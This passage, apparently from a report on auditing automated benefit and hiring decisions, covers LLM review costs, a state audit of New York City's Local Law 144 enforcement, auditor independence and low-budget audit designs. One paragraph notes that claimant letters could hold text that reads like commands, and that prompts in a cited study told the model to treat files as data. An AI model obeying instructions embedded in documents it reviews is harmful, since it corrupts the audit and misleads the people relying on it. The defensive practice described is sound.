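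The kinds of mistake matter as well as the number. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They got 72% of the facts right but less than 40% of the legal reasoning. Human examiners found that the most polished answer, from GPT-4.1, had "invented a problem not present in the case". Another model also graded the answers, and its marks differed substantially from the examiners' marks. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the scores are out of date. It is still worth checking fluent answers for invented issues, because a tired reviewer could easily accept one.

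Auditors would need people to review a random sample of the agency's files even if the model were excellent, because they could not otherwise show that it was excellent on those files. A model that scores well on legal exams could still misread the agency's scanned payslips, or make more mistakes in group B's files than in group A's. Auditors can use the sample to measure these errors and correct for them, as described earlier.

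A good model reduces the number of files that people have to read. In the earlier example of a model that caught 80% of wrong denials, 400 reviewed files gave the same precision as about 690 without the model. That would save about 1,800 hours of double review, worth $106,000. With a model whose kappa is 0.45, 400 reviewed files would give the same precision as only about 500 without it, even with the best weighting.

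Two precautions add to the cost. Auditors may need legal approval to send claimants' files to a model run by an outside company. They also have to keep the model from following instructions in the files, since a letter could contain a sentence that reads like a command. Every prompt in the coding-tools study included an instruction to treat the files as data.

### What state auditors found in New York City

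An audit with money and legal powers behind it can still find very little. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, reported on how New York City enforces Local Law 144, the hiring-tool law covered earlier. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the report in detail. Their firm sells advice on these audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. The state auditors covered July 2023 to June 2025. They interviewed city officials, read the city's procedures, made test calls to its 311 helpline, and repeated a review the city had already done.

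That review covered 32 companies that had published bias audits. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found one problem, and the state auditors found at least 17 in the same material, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. These are potential violations that nobody has tested at a hearing, and one company could account for several, so the count does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

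The city already had much of what it needed to investigate better. Its department had a written workbook for these investigations and an arrangement to get technical help from the city's technology office. The department knew its own staff had limited technical skills, but according to the state auditors, it used neither resource when it decided whether companies had broken the law. Hiring data scientists would have been expensive, but following the workbook and consulting another city office should have cost little.

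Complaints didn't make up for the weak reviews. The state auditors found that 75% of their test calls about hiring tools were misrouted and never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department had received very few complaints and had not tried to find out why. Job applicants also can't easily complain about a tool when the employer hides its use. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), written by two lawyers for an audience of employers, warns that often only a structured review can detect violations.

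Any auditor can make similar test calls. If an agency's helpline misroutes three-quarters of calls, ten test calls will almost certainly reveal the problem, and making them takes an afternoon. The example agency's auditors should do this before they draw any conclusion from the number of complaints it receives.

The state auditors made 13 recommendations. The city accepted ten and part of another, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more use of the technology office and closer review of bias audits. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. The department said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

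The point about resources may be fair, but the point about evidence is weak. The department would have had trouble seeing widespread non-compliance when most test complaints failed to reach it and its own review missed nearly everything the state auditors found. The refusals also leave open the largest gap, which is that a review that starts from published audits can't reach an employer that published nothing. All 32 companies had published an audit, but *Null Compliance* found audits for only 18 of 391 employers.

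The city's oversight of its own software has a similar weakness. A separate state audit criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but that count doesn't show how many tools are still unreported.

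### Who pays and who chooses the auditor

Under Local Law 144, the employer hires the auditor. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the tool, but one who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. *Auditing Work* (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and software companies. The law doesn't set a minimum impact ratio that a tool must meet to pass.

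These audits have no reliable market price. *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026) puts a basic audit of one tool at $1,500 to $2,000 and a complex one from a large firm at tens of thousands of dollars. Langley works for a company that charges $1,950, and most of its competitors don't publish prices. At the unemployment investigators' rate, $1,950 pays for about 34 hours of work, enough to re-examine five denied claims. A company can calculate impact ratios for that price but can't review enough files to be useful.

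A cheap audit can be accurate and still reassure people about a bad system. The example agency passes the four-fifths rule, so it could advertise an independent audit of its impact ratio while wrongly denying about 2,880 people a year. Anyone who commissions or reads an audit should ask whether the auditor checked any decisions against the facts.

Auditing in-house is cheaper but less credible. The National Academies guide advises against it for disparity studies because courts may reject the result as biased, and none of the state transport departments had tried it. The guide also recommends that a senior lawyer supervise the study, partly because many of the communications may then be privileged. DLA Piper also suggests that employers consider a privileged review of their bias audits. This is sensible advice for an organisation that fears a lawsuit but a serious drawback for everyone else,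 since Workday used privilege to withhold its bias-testing data.

The deployer can pay for the audit without controlling it. A regulator could collect the fee, choose the auditor and decide what the audit must cover. Federal grants fund the unemployment reviews, and the Department of Labor sets the sampling method and deadlines, although the investigators work for the states they check. States that hire contractors to review food aid cases must send the signed contracts to the federal agency, give it at least ten days' notice of contractor-led training, and let its staff attend, according to PolicyRisk's *Comments Invited on SNAP Quality Control Reporting Updates*. Overseeing training is important because trainers can teach every reviewer the same convenient interpretation of a rule.

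If the deployer has to choose its own auditor, the contract should at least let the auditor draw the sample and publish the results, and set a fee that doesn't depend on the findings.

### A smaller audit

A small council or an underfunded ombudsman may have access to the files but far less than $398,000 to spend. It should keep the written definition of a wrong denial, the random sample and the second reviewer, because reading more files won't make the result trustworthy without them. It can drop the separate strata and the regression. It can also drop the approved claims mixed in with the denials, though reviewers will then know they are reading only denials.

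| Design | Reviewers' hours | What it can support | What it can no longer support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random denials | 630 | A rough error rate | A comparison of groups, or separate rates for marked and unmarked denials |
| 30 random denials | 189 | A finding that a serious problem exists | A useful error rate, or a clean bill of health |
| No access to files | 269 for 40 reports | Findings about individuals, published rules and the complaints process | Any error rate, or a claim that the problem is common |

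With 100 files and an error rate of 14.4%, the margin of error would be about 7 points, so the number of wrong denials in a year could be from about 1,500 to 4,300. That range is enough to justify reopening claims. The margin on the difference between groups A and B would be about 14 points, so the audit could easily miss a gap of 9 points.

If the true rate of wrong denials were 14.4%, a sample of 30 files would include at least one 99% of the time. Having two reviewers check the sample would cost about $11,000, a cheap way to find out whether a larger audit is worth paying for. But if the reviewers found nothing wrong, the error rate could still be nearly 10%, so the agency should not be allowed to advertise the result as proof that its system works.

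Several small bodies that use the same software can share some of the work. The guide to disparity studies recommends joint studies for this reason, but warns that one slow partner can delay everyone. A joint study that included Minneapolis took from early 2024 to mid-2025 (Keen Independent, 2025). Councils with the same benefits software could share a manager, a definition of a wrong denial and the work of checking the program against the law. Each would still need its own random sample, because staff and records differ between councils.

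An organisation with no access to files has to rely on what claimants and the public can see. It can make test calls, compare the published rules with the statute, and help claimants request their own records. It can also search for published documents, which takes little time. If the students in *Null Compliance* searched once for each employer, for up to half an hour, the whole search took them less than 200 hours. Checking 40 claimants' reports at 6.72 hours each would cost an advice charity about $15,600 in staff time, or less if it used volunteers.

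If all 40 turned out to be wrong denials, the charity could demand payment for 40 people and would have a strong case for a proper audit.
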